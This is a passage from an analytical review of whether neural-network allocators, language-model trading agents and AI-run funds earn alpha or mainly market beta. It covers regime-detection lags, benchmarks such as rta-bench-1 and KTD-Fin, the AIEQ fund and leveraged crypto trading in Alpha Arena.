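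The best network, an LSTM with an attention layer, returned 7.9% after trading costs, against −4.5% for the S&P 500 and −10.0% for equal weighting. Two of the others also made money, and the remaining three lost between 6% and 13%. The S&P figure again leaves out dividends, which would have added about 3 points over the period. Even so, stock selection made a difference, because the networks had no other way to beat equal weighting.

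In the first two quarters of 2022, when the market was falling fastest, the best network trailed an older method that groups similar stocks and minimises risk. The network pulled ahead later, as its training data came to include the new conditions. It therefore offered little extra protection at the start of the decline, when an investor would have needed it.

Fernandes and Desell report that the network's higher Sharpe ratio is significant at p < 10⁻⁸. That test compares 30 training runs on the same 480 days, so it shows only that the network reliably does well on those days. An annual Sharpe ratio measured over 480 days has a standard error of about 0.7 from random market variation alone, and the network's ratio was 0.29.

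No betas are published, but the best network lost an average of 2.9% on its worst 5% of days, almost the same as the index's 2.8%, which suggests similar risk. Another network, DeformTime, lost an average of 5.8% on its worst 5% of days and had a drawdown of 46%, without any borrowing. It may have had a high beta or a few very large positions.

### How late a switch is recognised

Retraining adapts a model to a new regime only as data from that regime accumulate. The alternative is to estimate the current regime and give the model that estimate as an input. A common tool for this is the hidden Markov model, which assumes that the market is always in one of a few unobserved states, switches between them with fixed probabilities, and has a different distribution of returns in each.

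Raj (2025), in *Adaptive and Regime-Aware RL for Portfolio Optimization*, simulates markets with two states, normal and stress. A normal market has a 90% chance of staying normal in the next period, and a stressed one has a 60% chance of staying stressed. If p is the current probability of stress, the forecast for the next period is

q = 0.10 × (1 − p) + 0.60 × p

Once the next return arrives, Bayes' rule updates the forecast:

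new p = q × S / [q × S + (1 − q) × N]

S and N measure how likely that return is in a stressed and in a normal market.

Suppose each period is a month. Normal months average +1% with 4% volatility, and stressed months average −2% with 8% volatility. After a long calm stretch, p is about 7%. The market then enters stress.

| Month | Return | Forecast chance of stress (q) | S / N | Updated chance of stress (p) |
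|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4% | 14% | 1.1 | 14% |
| 2 | −6% | 17% | 2.0 | 30% |
| 3 | −8% | 25% | 4.7 | 61% |
| 4 | +8% | 41% | 1.1 | 42% |

A 4% loss is about as likely in either state, so the first month barely changes the model's estimate. The probability passes 50% only after the third month, when the market is already down 17%. An allocator that halves its stock holding then has taken the full loss and gets only half of the 8% rebound. It ends month 4 down 13.7%, while an investor who did nothing is down 10.3%.

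If the decline had continued, the switch would have helped. But with a 60% chance of persisting each month, stress lasts only two and a half months on average, less time than the model took to detect it. A sudden crash is easier to detect, but only after the loss has occurred. A 10% loss in the first month would immediately raise the model's estimated probability of stress from 7% to 67%. These lags are also calculated using the true switching probabilities and volatilities, which in practice the model has to estimate from a handful of past crises.

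Simpler indicators have lags too. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Portfolio Allocation*, first presented at a 2023 workshop, Sood, Papasotiriou and colleagues (2026) give their agent three measures of volatility: the S&P 500's volatility over the past 20 days, the ratio of that figure to its 60-day volatility, and the VIX, an index of the volatility implied by option prices. If daily volatility suddenly doubles, the ratio rises from 1 to about 1.2 after five days and 1.4 after twenty. After sixty days it is back at 1 even if volatility stays at the higher level, so the agent needs the other two measures as well. In the ten test years, 2012 to 2021, the S&P 500 lost money only in 2018, counting dividends.

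Raj feeds the probabilities from a three-state hidden Markov model to PPO agents that allocate money among shares, bonds, property, gold and Treasury bills. The reward divides return by a measure of volatility that counts stressed states up to three times as heavily. For an all-stock portfolio in the two-state example, this measure would rise from about 5% to 11% as the probability of stress rose from 7% to 61%. This gives the agent an incentive to cut risk, but the incentive grows only as fast as the probability of stress.

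The results don't show that this works. The basic agent had a drawdown of 73%, compared with 34% for a version with an LSTM, 23% for one with a transformer, and 29% for equal weighting. The basic agent's portfolio ended at about $1.1 trillion and the equal-weighted one at $43. If both started with $1, as the second figure suggests, the agent would have needed to earn 32% a year for a century, which is not believable for a mix of ordinary assets without borrowing. Raj acknowledges that the simulations are stylised and may be optimistic.

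There is also no clean test of the regime input. The one agent without it did very poorly, but that agent used a different learning algorithm too. Average returns in the regimes Raj compared differed by 4.5 points, which is not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.077). Raj reports no betas.

### Three markets, including nearly flat ones

Kashif and Ślepaczuk (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Diversified Portfolio Management Across Global Equity Markets*, ran a broader test on real prices. They trained agents on the Nasdaq-100, Nikkei 225 and Euro Stoxx 50 in a walk-forward test, with five years of training, one of validation and one of trading. Trading began in April 2009, just after the financial crisis, so 2008 appears only in the training data. The 2020 crash and the 2022 decline both occurred within a period when all three markets rose overall. No period in the study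 is a bear market from start to finish, but three are close to flat.

The table compares one agent with an index fund and with an equally weighted portfolio of recently strong stocks from the same index. The agent first splits its money between shares and cash, then divides the share portion among individual companies.

| Market and period | Index fund, return a year | Equal weighting | Agent | Index fund, drawdown | Agent, drawdown |
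|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq, 2009–2013 | 24.0% | 26.4% | 23.8% | 16% | 16% |
| Nasdaq, 2014–2019 | 17.6% | 16.9% | 13.6% | 23% | 20% |
| Nasdaq, 2020–2026 | 16.0% | 12.0% | 10.7% | 36% | 29% |
| Japan, 2009–2013 | 9.4% | 17.7% | 5.6% | 25% | 38% |
| Japan, 2014–2019 | 2.8% | 7.2% | 8.8% | 26% | 17% |
| Japan, 2020–2026 | 3.0% | 12.5% | 12.8% | 36% | 28% |
| Europe, 2009–2013 | 13.7% | 15.5% | 11.5% | 38% | 24% |
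| Europe, 2014–2019 | 1.7% | 7.1% | 7.2% | 31% | 18% |
| Europe, 2020–2026 | 7.7% | 7.4% | 6.9% | 39% | 30% |

The agent trailed the index fund in all six periods when the fund made more than 3% a year, and beat it by 5 to 10 points in the other three periods, when the fund made 3% or less. Kashif and Ślepaczuk conclude that these agents add the most value when markets are uncertain and lack a strong trend.

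But equal weighting did almost as well in those three periods, so most of the agent's lead over the index fund had little to do with learning. Part of the lead may come from exchange rates. The Japanese and European index funds trade in New York in dollars, and the euro lost about 18% against the dollar between the start of 2014 and the end of 2019. If the agent's returns are in euros and yen, as prices from local exchanges would be, they don't include those currency losses. The Japanese fund also follows a broader index than the Nikkei 225.

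In the flat periods, the agent earned about the same return as equal weighting with 10% to 20% less volatility. The reduction may come from holding cash at good moments, from choosing less volatile shares, or both. Versions that could hold cash generally had smaller drawdowns than versions that had to stay fully invested. Over the whole Nasdaq test, this agent's drawdown was 29%, compared with 34% and 41% for the two fully invested agents. But those agents also trained on a different reward, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of cash.

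No agent's average return was significantly higher than the index fund's in any of the three markets. In Europe, four of the five agents had a significant alpha, with the best at about 5% a year. Kashif and Ślepaczuk estimated betas in the same regression but reported only the alphas. The European alphas are probably too high. European exchanges close several hours before New York does, so the fund's daily return includes news that the agents' stocks reflect only the next day. This mismatch lowers the estimated beta, and every 0.1 by which beta is underestimated adds about 1 percentage point a year to alpha.

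One of the fully invested agents is the most likely case of high beta in the study. Its reward was its return minus the index's, which still favours market exposure, as it did for AlphaZeroBeta. On the Nasdaq it returned 19.7% a year against 19.3% for the index fund, with volatility of 24% against 20% and a drawdown of 41% against 35%. Its beta was at most 1.19. It was above one if the agent's correlation with the fund was higher than 0.84, as one would expect for a portfolio of Nasdaq-100 shares. Kashif and Ślepaczuk don't break down this agent's results by period, so they don't show how it did in 2022.

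## Language-model trading agents in a rally, a bear market and a crash

The allocators discussed so far mostly acquired their market exposure in training. A prompted language model's exposure depends instead on how the model responds to the prices and news in its prompt, so its exposure may differ considerably from that of a network trained on past returns.

Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, measured the market exposure of language-model trading agents with a benchmark called rta-bench-1. Six models traded three periods of the US market: the rally of January to November 2026, the bear market of 2022, and the crash and rebound of 2020. Wang reports a beta for each of the 91 runs, which few studies of learned allocators do.

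The agents started with $100,000 of simulated money and could hold shares in up to ten of 56 large US companies at a time. They made decisions after the close of every fifth trading day, and their orders filled at the next day's opening price, with trading costs. In the main runs they could not borrow or sell short, and idle cash earned the return on Treasury bills. The prompt described the market, the portfolio and each stock's recent prices and news, but did not recommend a trading style.

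### Keeping the future out

A backtest that files news by date can let an agent trade on news before its publication. If a company reports earnings at 16:05 and the backtest files the headline under that day, an agent trading at the 16:00 close already has it. Wang tested a simple rule that buys after good earnings or guidance news and shorts after bad news. With headlines filed by date, the rule earned 0.32% per trade in 2026. When each headline appeared only after its publication minute and trades took place at the next open, it lost 0.07% per trade. rta-bench-1 uses the stricter timing.

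The benchmark also checks finished runs for leaks. It replaces all prices and headlines after a chosen day with random ones, then replays the model's recorded replies. Every prompt up to that day should stay identical, and any change means the prompt contained information from the future. The software originally tested fixed days, none of which was a decision day in the 2026 runs, so it missed all the one-day leaks that Wang had planted there. Once it tested the agents' decision days, it caught all 48 planted leaks, and the 109 recorded runs that Wang checked all passed.

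Models can also memorize a period from their training data, and all six finished training after 2022. Wang therefore made 48 of the runs "blind" by labeling the stocks S01, S02 and so on, replacing dates with day numbers, and rescaling prices to start at 100. The other 43 runs show the real names. Live tests avoid the memory problem, but each trading day happens only once, so nobody can repeat a live test with a new model.

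### Exposure and stock choice

Wang regressed each run's daily returns on four factors:

r_p − r_f = α + β(SPY − r_f) + s(small companies − SPY) + g(Nasdaq-100 − SPY) + m(recent winners − recent losers) + ε

SPY is a fund that tracks the S&P 500, and s, g and m measure the portfolio's exposure to small companies, growth stocks and momentum.

A separate test scores the individual decisions. Suppose an agent buys a chip maker. Wang calculates how far the stock beats SPY over the next five trading days, then repeats the calculation 1,000 times, each time with another company picked at random from the same sector. An agent with no skill should rank at the 50th percentile on average. The random companies benefit from the same market and sector moves, so an agent can't score well just by buying technology stocks in a good week for technology.

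The table shows average returns for the blind runs, with betas in brackets. The trend rule trades the same 56 stocks according to their moving averages.

| | 2026 rally | 2022 bear market | 2020 crash and rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +7.8% (0.35) | −3.7% (0.29) | +0.9% (0.30) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +6.3% (0.70) | −8.4% (0.46) | +13.7% (0.47) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +7.2% (0.59) | −5.3% (0.58) | +16.9% (0.50) |
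| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +8.1% (0.59) | +0.4% (0.55) | +25.4% (0.34) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +2.4% (0.23) | +1.4% (0.01) | +7.4% (0.23) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6% (0.19) | −1.6% (0.25) | +10.6% (0.19) |
| SPY | +12.1% | −18.6% | +17.2% |
| All 56 stocks, equally weighted | +11.4% | −12.4% | +40.1% |
| Trend rule | +19.0% | −5.9% | +67.4% |

None of the 91 runs had a significant alpha, and the average alpha was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to +0.1%. In the median run, factor exposures accounted for 78% of the return, counting the size of each part and ignoring its sign. For example, if exposures earn 8 points and alpha loses 2, the exposures' share is 80%, even though the total return is 6 points.

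The decision scores are consistent with this result. The runs ranked at the 54th percentile on average, with seven above the 95th and six below the 5th, where chance would put four or five at each end. Wang also replaced every holding with a random stock from the same sector while keeping the daily weights, and the agents' returns then ranked at the 48th percentile on average. The stocks they sold beat SPY by 0.32% over the next five days, so selling cost them a little.

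News didn't help much either. The five models that traded regularly all tended to choose stocks with good news, but the news score had almost no correlation with the following week's returns (0.004). When Wang removed the headlines from two models' prompts, their average return fell by only 0.3 points, well within the range of chance.

### Market exposure without high beta

Across all 91 runs, beta ranged from 0.01 to 0.90, so no agent had more market exposure than an index fund. The agents' returns still came mainly from market and style exposure. These results support the market-exposure claim but count against the high-beta claim.

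The agents' betas were low mainly because they held so much cash. The blind runs held an average of 57% of their capital in stocks in 2026, 44% in 2022 and 49% in 2020, and their betas averaged about 0.43, 0.34 and 0.33. Dividing each beta by the stock share suggests that the stocks had betas of roughly 0.7 to 0.8, so the agents don't seem to have favoured especially volatile companies. This estimate is rough because the stock share changed over time. The betas also come from a regression that includes a growth factor. A regression on the market alone would give somewhat higher betas for agents that leaned towards growth stocks and lower ones for those that leaned away.

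A simple benchmark portfolio holds the agents' average stock share, split equally among all 56 companies, and keeps the rest in cash. The figures below ignore interest.

| Period | Average share in stocks | Average return, blind runs | Same share in all 56 stocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 57% | +5.5% | +6.5% |
| 2022 | 44% | −4.0% | −5.5% |
| 2020 | 49% | +8.8% | +19.6% |

In 2026 and 2022, the average agent did about as well as this passive mix. All six models lost less than SPY in 2022, but that doesn't necessarily show good risk management, because leaving 56% of the money in cash would have had much the same result. In 2020, the agents earned less than half as much as the mix.

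### Selling near the bottom of the 2020 crash

At the market's peak on 19 February 2020, the blind runs held an average of 69% of their capital in stocks. At the low on 23 March they held 14%, and by the end of June, after most of the rebound, they had returned to only 42%.

To illustrate what this costs, suppose the market falls 33.7%, as SPY did, and then recovers fully, with the fall and the rebound each taking two equal percentage steps. The agent holds 69% in stocks for the first step of the fall and roughly the midpoint of 69% and 14% for the second. It holds 14% for the first step of the rebound and roughly the midpoint of 14% and 42% for the second.

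| Step | Share in stocks | Market at end | Portfolio at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 100 | 100 |
| Fall, first half | 69% | 81.4 | 87.2 |
| Fall, second half | 42% | 66.3 | 80.4 |
| Rebound, first half | 14% | 81.4 | 82.9 |
| Rebound, second half | 28% | 100 | 88.2 |

The market is back where it started, but the agent's portfolio is down 12%. An investor who kept a constant 38% in stocks, the average of the agent's four allocations, would be up 2%. The agent's average exposure is modest, and most of the loss comes from holding more stock during the fall than during the rebound.

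Bad timing also lowers the measured alpha, as in the earlier example of a changing beta. In the blind 2020 runs, average alpha was −8.4% a year for GPT-5.6 Luna and −9.2% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Some of that is probably due to mistimed exposure rather than poor stock choice, since random holdings with the same daily weights did about as well as the agents' own.

The prompt may have contributed. It labels the market "risk-on", "neutral", "uncertain" or "risk-off", using indicators such as recent trend and volatility. Like the regime estimates in the previous section, these labels change only after prices have moved. An agent that sells when the label turns to "risk-off" and buys back when it improves will tend to do both late.

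### Real names and borrowed money

Showing the models the real names and dates raised beta by an average of 0.21. Beta was higher in 38 of 43 pairs of runs matched on model, period and seed. Most of the increase came from GPT-5.6 Luna, whose beta rose by 0.36 on average, compared with about 0.11 for the other models. Luna's averages are below.

| Period | Beta, blind | Beta, named | Return, blind | Return, named |
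|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.35 | 0.73 | +7.8% | +9.1% |
| 2022 | 0.29 | 0.56 | −3.7% | −9.7% |
| 2020 | 0.30 | 0.71 | +0.9% | +14.4% |

Familiar names seem to have made Luna invest more, whichever way the market was going. Recall of which stocks had risen does not seem to explain this. When asked how individual stocks had moved in 2022, with no data in the prompt, Luna gave answers that had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the true moves. That recall should have led it to hold less stock in the named 2022 runs, but it held more and lost 6 points more as a result. In a separate forecasting test, adding the names did not improve its predictions.

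Wang also tested whether models would borrow if they could. The test used Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a lighter version that was not in the main runs. They traded a shorter list of nine large stocks and index funds in long-only accounts, accounts that allowed short selling, and margin accounts that allowed total positions of up to twice the investor's capital. The prompt for the margin accounts explained this limit. No model borrowed, and the margin accounts held positions worth 47% of capital on average.

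Price moves between decisions pushed gross exposure as high as 125%. For example, an account with $100 of capital, $50 long and $50 short has gross exposure of 100%. If the shorted stocks rise 20% and the others don't move, the account has $110 of positions and $90 of capital, so its gross exposure is 122%.

The effect of short selling again depended on timing. It raised the average return by 9 points in 2022 but lowered it by 14.4 points in 2020, when the agents opened their short positions after the crash. The models' caution about leverage may not extend to other prompts. An operator who asks for the highest possible return, or whose software multiplies the model's positions, could still have a high beta. Wang found that instructions can easily change how much stock an agent holds (one line asking for cash was enough), but they did not improve its choice of stocks.

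### How long alpha takes to detect

The lack of significant alphas in single runs is weak evidence by itself. A run covers about a year, and the median standard error on its alpha is 7.2 percentage points. That error shrinks with the square root of the number of years, so the time a true alpha needs to reach two standard errors is

years = (2 × 7.2 / alpha)²

For an alpha of 3% a year, which would be very valuable, this gives (14.4 / 3)², or about 23 years. An alpha of 5% takes about 8 years and one of 10% about 2. Even after 23 years, an agent with a true alpha of 3% would have only about an even chance of passing the test, because its estimated alpha is as likely to fall below 3% as above it. An 80% chance would take more than 45 years.

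Repeating the same year reduces only the noise between seeds, which left two runs of the same model 5.2 points apart on average.

The average alpha across all 91 runs is more informative. Its interval suggests that an average alpha of even 1% is unlikely, although one agent could still be unusually good. The interval is probably too narrow because it treats the 18 combinations of model and period as independent. The models traded the same stocks in the same three periods and shared a bias toward good news, so chance may have raised or lowered their alphas together.

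### Limits of the benchmark

The stock list contains today's largest US companies, so it favours survivors, as Huang and colleagues' pool did. This is why holding all 56 stocks in equal amounts returned 40.1% in 2020, 23 percentage points more than SPY. The bias helps both the agents and the trend rule and should raise measured alpha, so an average alpha below zero is stronger evidence against skill than it would be on an unbiased list. The comparison with random stocks is less affected because the agents' stocks and the random ones come from the same list.

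The six models ranged from small to mid-size, and there is only weak evidence that the stronger ones do better. Sonnet 4.6 had some of the best results, including alphas of +1.8% in 2026 and +3.6% in 2020, but it had one blind run per period, and neither alpha is close to significant. GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Llama 3.2 3B account for 78 of the 91 runs, and Llama rarely traded.

Wang's agents made one model call per decision, with no research tools or long-term memory, and used only public prices and news. Agents that have proprietary data or trade smaller companies could do better. Three periods are a small sample of market conditions, and only the 2020 period includes a sudden crash.

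### Chinese stocks and a different decomposition

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with larger models and Chinese stocks. In *From Knowing to Doing*, they introduced a benchmark called KTD-Fin and had ten language models trade stocks in the CSI 300 index from January 2024 to April 2026. They replaced company names and dates with codes. When other language models tried to identify the companies, their first guess was right at most 3% of the time.

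Zhu and colleagues split the returns by running a regression across all the stocks for each day. The intercept is the return common to every stock that day, and the slopes are the returns to nine styles, including momentum and volatility. The rest of a stock's return is specific to that company. Applying an agent's portfolio weights to these parts gives the common, style and selection columns below. The columns are sums of daily returns, so they don't add up to the compounded total.

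| Model | Total return | Common | Style | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +85.3% | +41.8 | +29.2 | −0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | +61.3% | +40.0 | +11.8 | −14.9 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | +61.0% | +42.5 | +15.5 | −4.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +58.8% | +35.0 | +16.6 | +0.2 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | +56.3% | +29.6 | +26.4 | −7.4 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | +21.9% | +29.5 | +17.5 | −13.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +8.3% | +38.3 | +23.6 | −38.5 |
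| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +1.4% | +38.5 | +23.1 | −43.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | −3.6% | +39.5 | +27.5 | −61.9 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | −24.2% | +32.1 | +22.0 | −77.8 |

The index returned 36.9%, and five of the ten models beat it. The split attributes Qwen3.6-Plus's whole lead to style, although a normal leaderboard would make it look like a superb stock picker. Only Claude Opus 4.7 had a selection figure above zero, at 0.2 points.

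Zhu and colleagues give no standard errors for these figures, so the small ones are best read as showing no visible skill. The four worst are harder to dismiss as noise. Those models also traded the most, turning over 73 to 101 times their capital each year. At the benchmark's fees, that much trading costs roughly 16 to 22 points over the whole period. If the selection column includes fees, they explain part of the shortfall, but poor choices must account for most of it.

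GPT-5.5's figures warrant more caution. A compounded return of 61.3% requires daily returns that add up to at least 47.8%, but the three parts of its return add up to only 36.9%. The total is the median of several runs and the parts are averages, so the gap may mean that the runs differed widely.

KTD-Fin doesn't establish whether the language models held high-beta portfolios. Its regression gives every stock the same exposure to the common return, so any extra sensitivity of volatile stocks to the market is counted as style. The language models leaned slightly towards volatile stocks and strongly towards those that had been rising during trading hours, while a comparison group of 18 trained forecasting models leaned towards calmer stocks. The language models' worst drawdowns ranged from 16% to 50%, against 7% to 22% for the trained models. Some of the language models' portfolios may have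 had high betas, but Zhu and colleagues don't report portfolio betas.

### Smaller drawdowns in StockBench

*STOCKBENCH* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 20 large Dow Jones stocks over 82 trading days, from March to June 2025. Holding equal amounts of all 20 returned 0.4%, with a drawdown of 15.2%. Eight of the 13 models in the main results returned more, up to 2.5%, and all 13 had smaller drawdowns, from 11.2% to 14.9%. Chen and colleagues interpret this as effective management of downside risk.

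Holding less stock would also reduce the drawdown. The agents started entirely in cash, shortly before the market dropped in April, while the passive portfolio was fully invested from the first day. An investor with 74% of their money in the 20 stocks and the rest in cash would also have had a drawdown of about 11%. Without knowing how much cash the agents held, or their betas, it's impossible to tell whether skill or caution limited their losses.

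The higher returns are weak evidence too. Chance alone produces a gap of about 4 points over 82 days if the part of an agent's return that the market doesn't explain is as noisy as in Wang's runs. The test also ignores trading costs.

Chen and colleagues compared agents with a passive portfolio in a falling market, from January to April 2025, and a rising one, from May to August. Every agent trailed the portfolio in the first period and beat it in the second. High beta could explain this pattern, but so could poor stock choices in the first period and lucky ones in the second. The results are hard to reconcile with good management of downside risk.

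Older agents also had trouble in falling markets when tested over longer periods. In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran the agents FinMem and FinAgent on data from 2004 to 2024, including companies that were later delisted. On randomly chosen stocks, FinMem lost 0.1% a year and FinAgent gained 4.5%, while buying and holding the same stocks earned 6.7%. Li and colleagues conclude that the agents were too cautious in rising markets and too aggressive in falling ones.

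Wang's agents were also cautious but sold heavily in the 2020 crash. They may have differed from FinMem and FinAgent because those systems traded each stock separately, while Wang's agents managed a whole portfolio and received a warning when the market turned risky.

### Buy calls with a beta above one

The clearest evidence of high beta comes from a smaller live study. *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) collected daily Buy and Sell calls from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed stocks, mostly technology companies, from February to November 2026. Zhang scored each call as a separate position held for about a month. Claude's calls had a beta of 1.61 against the Nasdaq-100, Gemini's 1.50 and DeepSeek's 1.20.

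When all three models rated the same stock, they all rated it a Buy about 96% of the time, and fewer than 2% of Claude's ratings were Sells. A model that recommends nearly every stock it considers will have roughly the beta of the list, and this list was full of volatile companies. After Zhang controlled for standard style factors, none of the three models had a significantly positive alpha.

These betas are consistent with Wang's because Zhang measured only the recommended positions, while Wang measured whole portfolios, including cash, drawn from a list that covers 11 sectors. A portfolio with half its money in stocks with a beta of 1.5 and half in cash has a beta of 0.75. An investor who put everything into the Buy calls would have no cash to lower the beta. In the sell-off of October and November 2026, the Nasdaq-100 fell 19.7%, and positions with a beta of 1.61 would be expected to lose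 about 32%.

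## AI-run funds and trading agents with real money

A fund or agent that trades with real money produces a single record, which its developer can't replace with a better backtest. Comparisons of these records still have some selection bias, because funds that do badly tend to close and drop out. CXO Advisory reviewed ten exchange-traded funds that use AI to pick assets, and only eight were still available.

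### AIEQ and the 2022 bear market

AIEQ, one of the oldest AI-run funds still operating, opened in October 2017. EquBot supplies its stock-selection model, which runs on IBM's Watson platform and analyses financial statements, news, social media and analysts' reports on thousands of US companies. According to the trading platform Composer, AIEQ was originally an actively managed fund of 30 to 70 companies. ETF Research Center says the fund aims to beat US benchmarks at equivalent volatility, so a beta well above one would have been a hidden market exposure.

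The table compares AIEQ's yearly returns, taken from the StockNews profile *AI Powered Equity ETF (AIEQ)*, with MSCI's index of large, medium and small US companies. Neither set of returns seems to include dividends, which would raise the index's return by about one percentage point a year more than the fund's. The last column shows what a fund with a beta of 1.2 and no alpha would have earned, ignoring interest.

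| Year | AIEQ | US market | 1.2 × US market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | +25.4% | +19.0% | +22.8% |
| 2021 | +20.1% | +24.4% | +29.3% |
| 2022 | −31.9% | −20.5% | −24.6% |
| 2023 | +26.5% | +24.2% | +29.1% |
| 2024 | +12.5% | +22.2% | +26.6% |

The 1.2 is the slope of a line fitted through these five years, with a standard error of about 0.19, so the data can't rule out a beta of one. The estimate also depends almost entirely on 2022, since the market returned between 19% and 24% in each of the other years. *Move Over, ChatGPT. AI-Powered ETF Outperforms This Year* (2023) reports that AIEQ had gained 13.5% that year by 27 January, more than a total-market index fund, which also fits a high beta.

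Borrowing doesn't explain AIEQ's 2022 loss. Amplify ETFs' *AI Powered Equity ETF Schedule of Investments* puts 99% of the fund in common stocks at year-end, so it had not used borrowed money to buy more shares. The filing for that date by ETF Managers Trust, which then housed the fund, lists $28.7 million of liabilities against $93.4 million of net assets, but that money was probably collateral from lending shares to short sellers. Any beta above one therefore came from the kind of shares AIEQ held. Composer's list of funds whose returns resemble AIEQ's includes one for small growth companies and one for high-beta members of the S&P 500, although a vendor's list is weak evidence.

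High beta also doesn't fully explain AIEQ's returns. AIEQ would have needed a beta of about 1.6 to lose 31.9% through market exposure alone, and at that beta it should have gained about 35% in 2024, but it gained 12.5%. Poor stock selection or an unlucky style must account for much of the shortfall. Over the five years, AIEQ gained about 46% and the market about 79%. The fitted alpha is about −6% a year, with a standard error of roughly 4 points.

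Owning shares while shares rose explains AIEQ's profits well, and its beta was probably somewhat above one around 2022. AIEQ looks better when compared with other funds. ETF Database's *Amplify AI Powered Equity ETF* shows a five-year return of 6.6% a year, against an average of 4.7% for its category.

Amplify ETFs now issues AIEQ, with Tidal Investments as sub-adviser, and the fund follows an index whose holdings EquBot's model selects and updates monthly. Amplify gives a one-year return for this index but no three-year return, so the fund probably switched to it after October 2023. In the year to October 2026, the fund returned 6.6% and the index 7.4%, a gap about equal to the 0.75% annual fee. AIEQ now holds 161 companies, nearly all of them large, so its 2022 beta is a poor guide to its current beta, which Amplify's fund page doesn't give.

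### Other AI-run funds

"AI fund" can mean a fund that uses AI to choose its holdings or one that buys AI companies. *A Study on the Performance of Actively and Passively Managed Artificial Intelligence* (Rompotis, 2026) covers 25 active and 22 passive funds traded on US exchanges, most of which buy AI companies. The active funds had an average beta of 1.05 against a broad US index, and 15 of them had betas above one. Four had a significantly positive alpha and four had a significantly negative one. These figures fit the market-exposure claim, but a beta of 1.05 is not high, and it mostly reflects the funds' focus on AI companies rather than a model's decisions.

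Sovbetov, Hatipoglu and Can (2026) compared 21 funds run with AI with funds that buy AI companies. In a passage quoted by the newsletter harbourfrontquant, they report that the AI-run funds had lower betas and milder losses, but they found no distinct alpha from using AI. Because AI and technology shares are volatile, the AI-run funds' betas could be lower than the other group's and still be one or higher.

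Mutual funds run with AI also perform much like the market. According to Swedroe's summary, Chen and Ren (2022) found that the funds' performance was statistically indistinguishable from the market's in 25 of 26 months and that the funds showed no skill at market timing. The AI funds beat funds run by people, partly because they traded less. Alpha Architect (2024) gives their annual turnover as 31%, compared with 72% for the human-run funds.

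Evidence on how AI-run funds perform in falling markets is mixed. Rompotis cites a 2025 study by Deng in which AI-driven funds did significantly worse than institutional investors in bear markets because they failed to adapt. This doesn't contradict the findings of Sovbetov and colleagues, who used a different comparison, technology shares. EquBot's international fund, AIIQ, fits Deng's finding better. ETF Database's *AI Powered International Equity ETF* shows a one-year loss of 23.5%, against 16.6% for its category, and no longer lists any holdings. Hedge funds are a different case because they can sell short. The AI-driven hedge funds in NBER's *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* had returns almost uncorrelated with one another.

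### Leverage and liquidation in Alpha Arena

Unlike AIEQ, the language models in Alpha Arena could use leverage to reach a high beta. In October 2025, the research company Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade perpetual futures on six cryptocurrencies. A perpetual future is a contract that follows a coin's price and never expires. Every two or three minutes, each model received prices, technical indicators and its account details, but no news. It could buy, short, hold or close, and it chose the size and leverage of each position without human approval.

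To open a leveraged position, a trader sets aside part of its value as margin. At 20 times leverage, $1,000 of margin supports a $20,000 position, and a 1% price move gains or loses 20% of the margin. The exchange closes the position by force, or liquidates it, when the remaining margin falls below a minimum fraction of the position's value, called the maintenance margin. For a long position with its own separate margin, this happens at

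liquidation price = entry price × (1 − 1/L) / (1 − m)

where L is the leverage and m the maintenance margin. If m is 1.3%, a position at 2 times leverage survives a fall of up to 49%. At 5 times leverage the limit is 19%, and at 20 times it is just under 4%.

Liquidation makes a temporary loss permanent. If a coin drops 5% and then recovers, an investor who owns it outright breaks even, while a trader at 20 times leverage has already lost most or all of the margin. A range-bound market can therefore ruin a highly leveraged trader who is right about where the price will end up.

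Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes one trade by Claude Sonnet 4.5. On 19 October, with $10,259 in its account, Claude bought 0.62 bitcoin at $108,026, a position worth about $67,000. The trade used 20 times leverage, so it required about $3,350 of margin, a third of the account. The liquidation price was $103,972, 3.8% below the purchase price. Claude also set a stop-loss, an order to sell if bitcoin fell 1.5%, which would have limited the loss to about a tenth of the account unless the price jumped past it. Bitcoin rose 2.8% within 16 hours and reached Claude's profit target. The trade made about $1,840, or 18% of the account.

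An account's exposure depends on all its positions, not only the leverage on one. Shortly before that sale, Claude's account was worth $12,300 and held $68,700 of bitcoin, $12,700 of XRP and $9,800 of ether, all long, so its exposure was 7.4 times its capital. If the three coins moved one-for-one with the crypto market, the account's beta to that market was about 7.4, and a 5% fall in the market would have cost it 37%. This is the clearest case of very high exposure among the live records, although it is one moment in one account.

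### Who chose the risk, and what happened to it

Claude chose the coin, the direction and the leverage, but Nof1 had pushed the models towards large positions. In early trials, the models traded so often that fees dominated their results. Nof1 then rewrote the prompt to encourage fewer, larger positions, introduced leverage, and tied position size to each model's stated confidence. The goal was to maximise profit. In Wang's simulated margin accounts, where the prompt recommended no trading style, no model borrowed. The models and assets also differed, but the mandate probably explains much of the difference in borrowing.

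The models behaved differently under the same mandate. The table combines Nof1's observations, some from trials before the contest, with the final balances in ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*.

| Model | Direction | Trading style | Final balance | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | Not given | Largest positions, one or two at a time | $12,231 | +22% |
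| DeepSeek V3.1 | Not given | Wide stop-losses and profit targets | $10,489 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Rarely short | One or two positions at a time | $5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Often short | Most trades | $5,445 | −46% |
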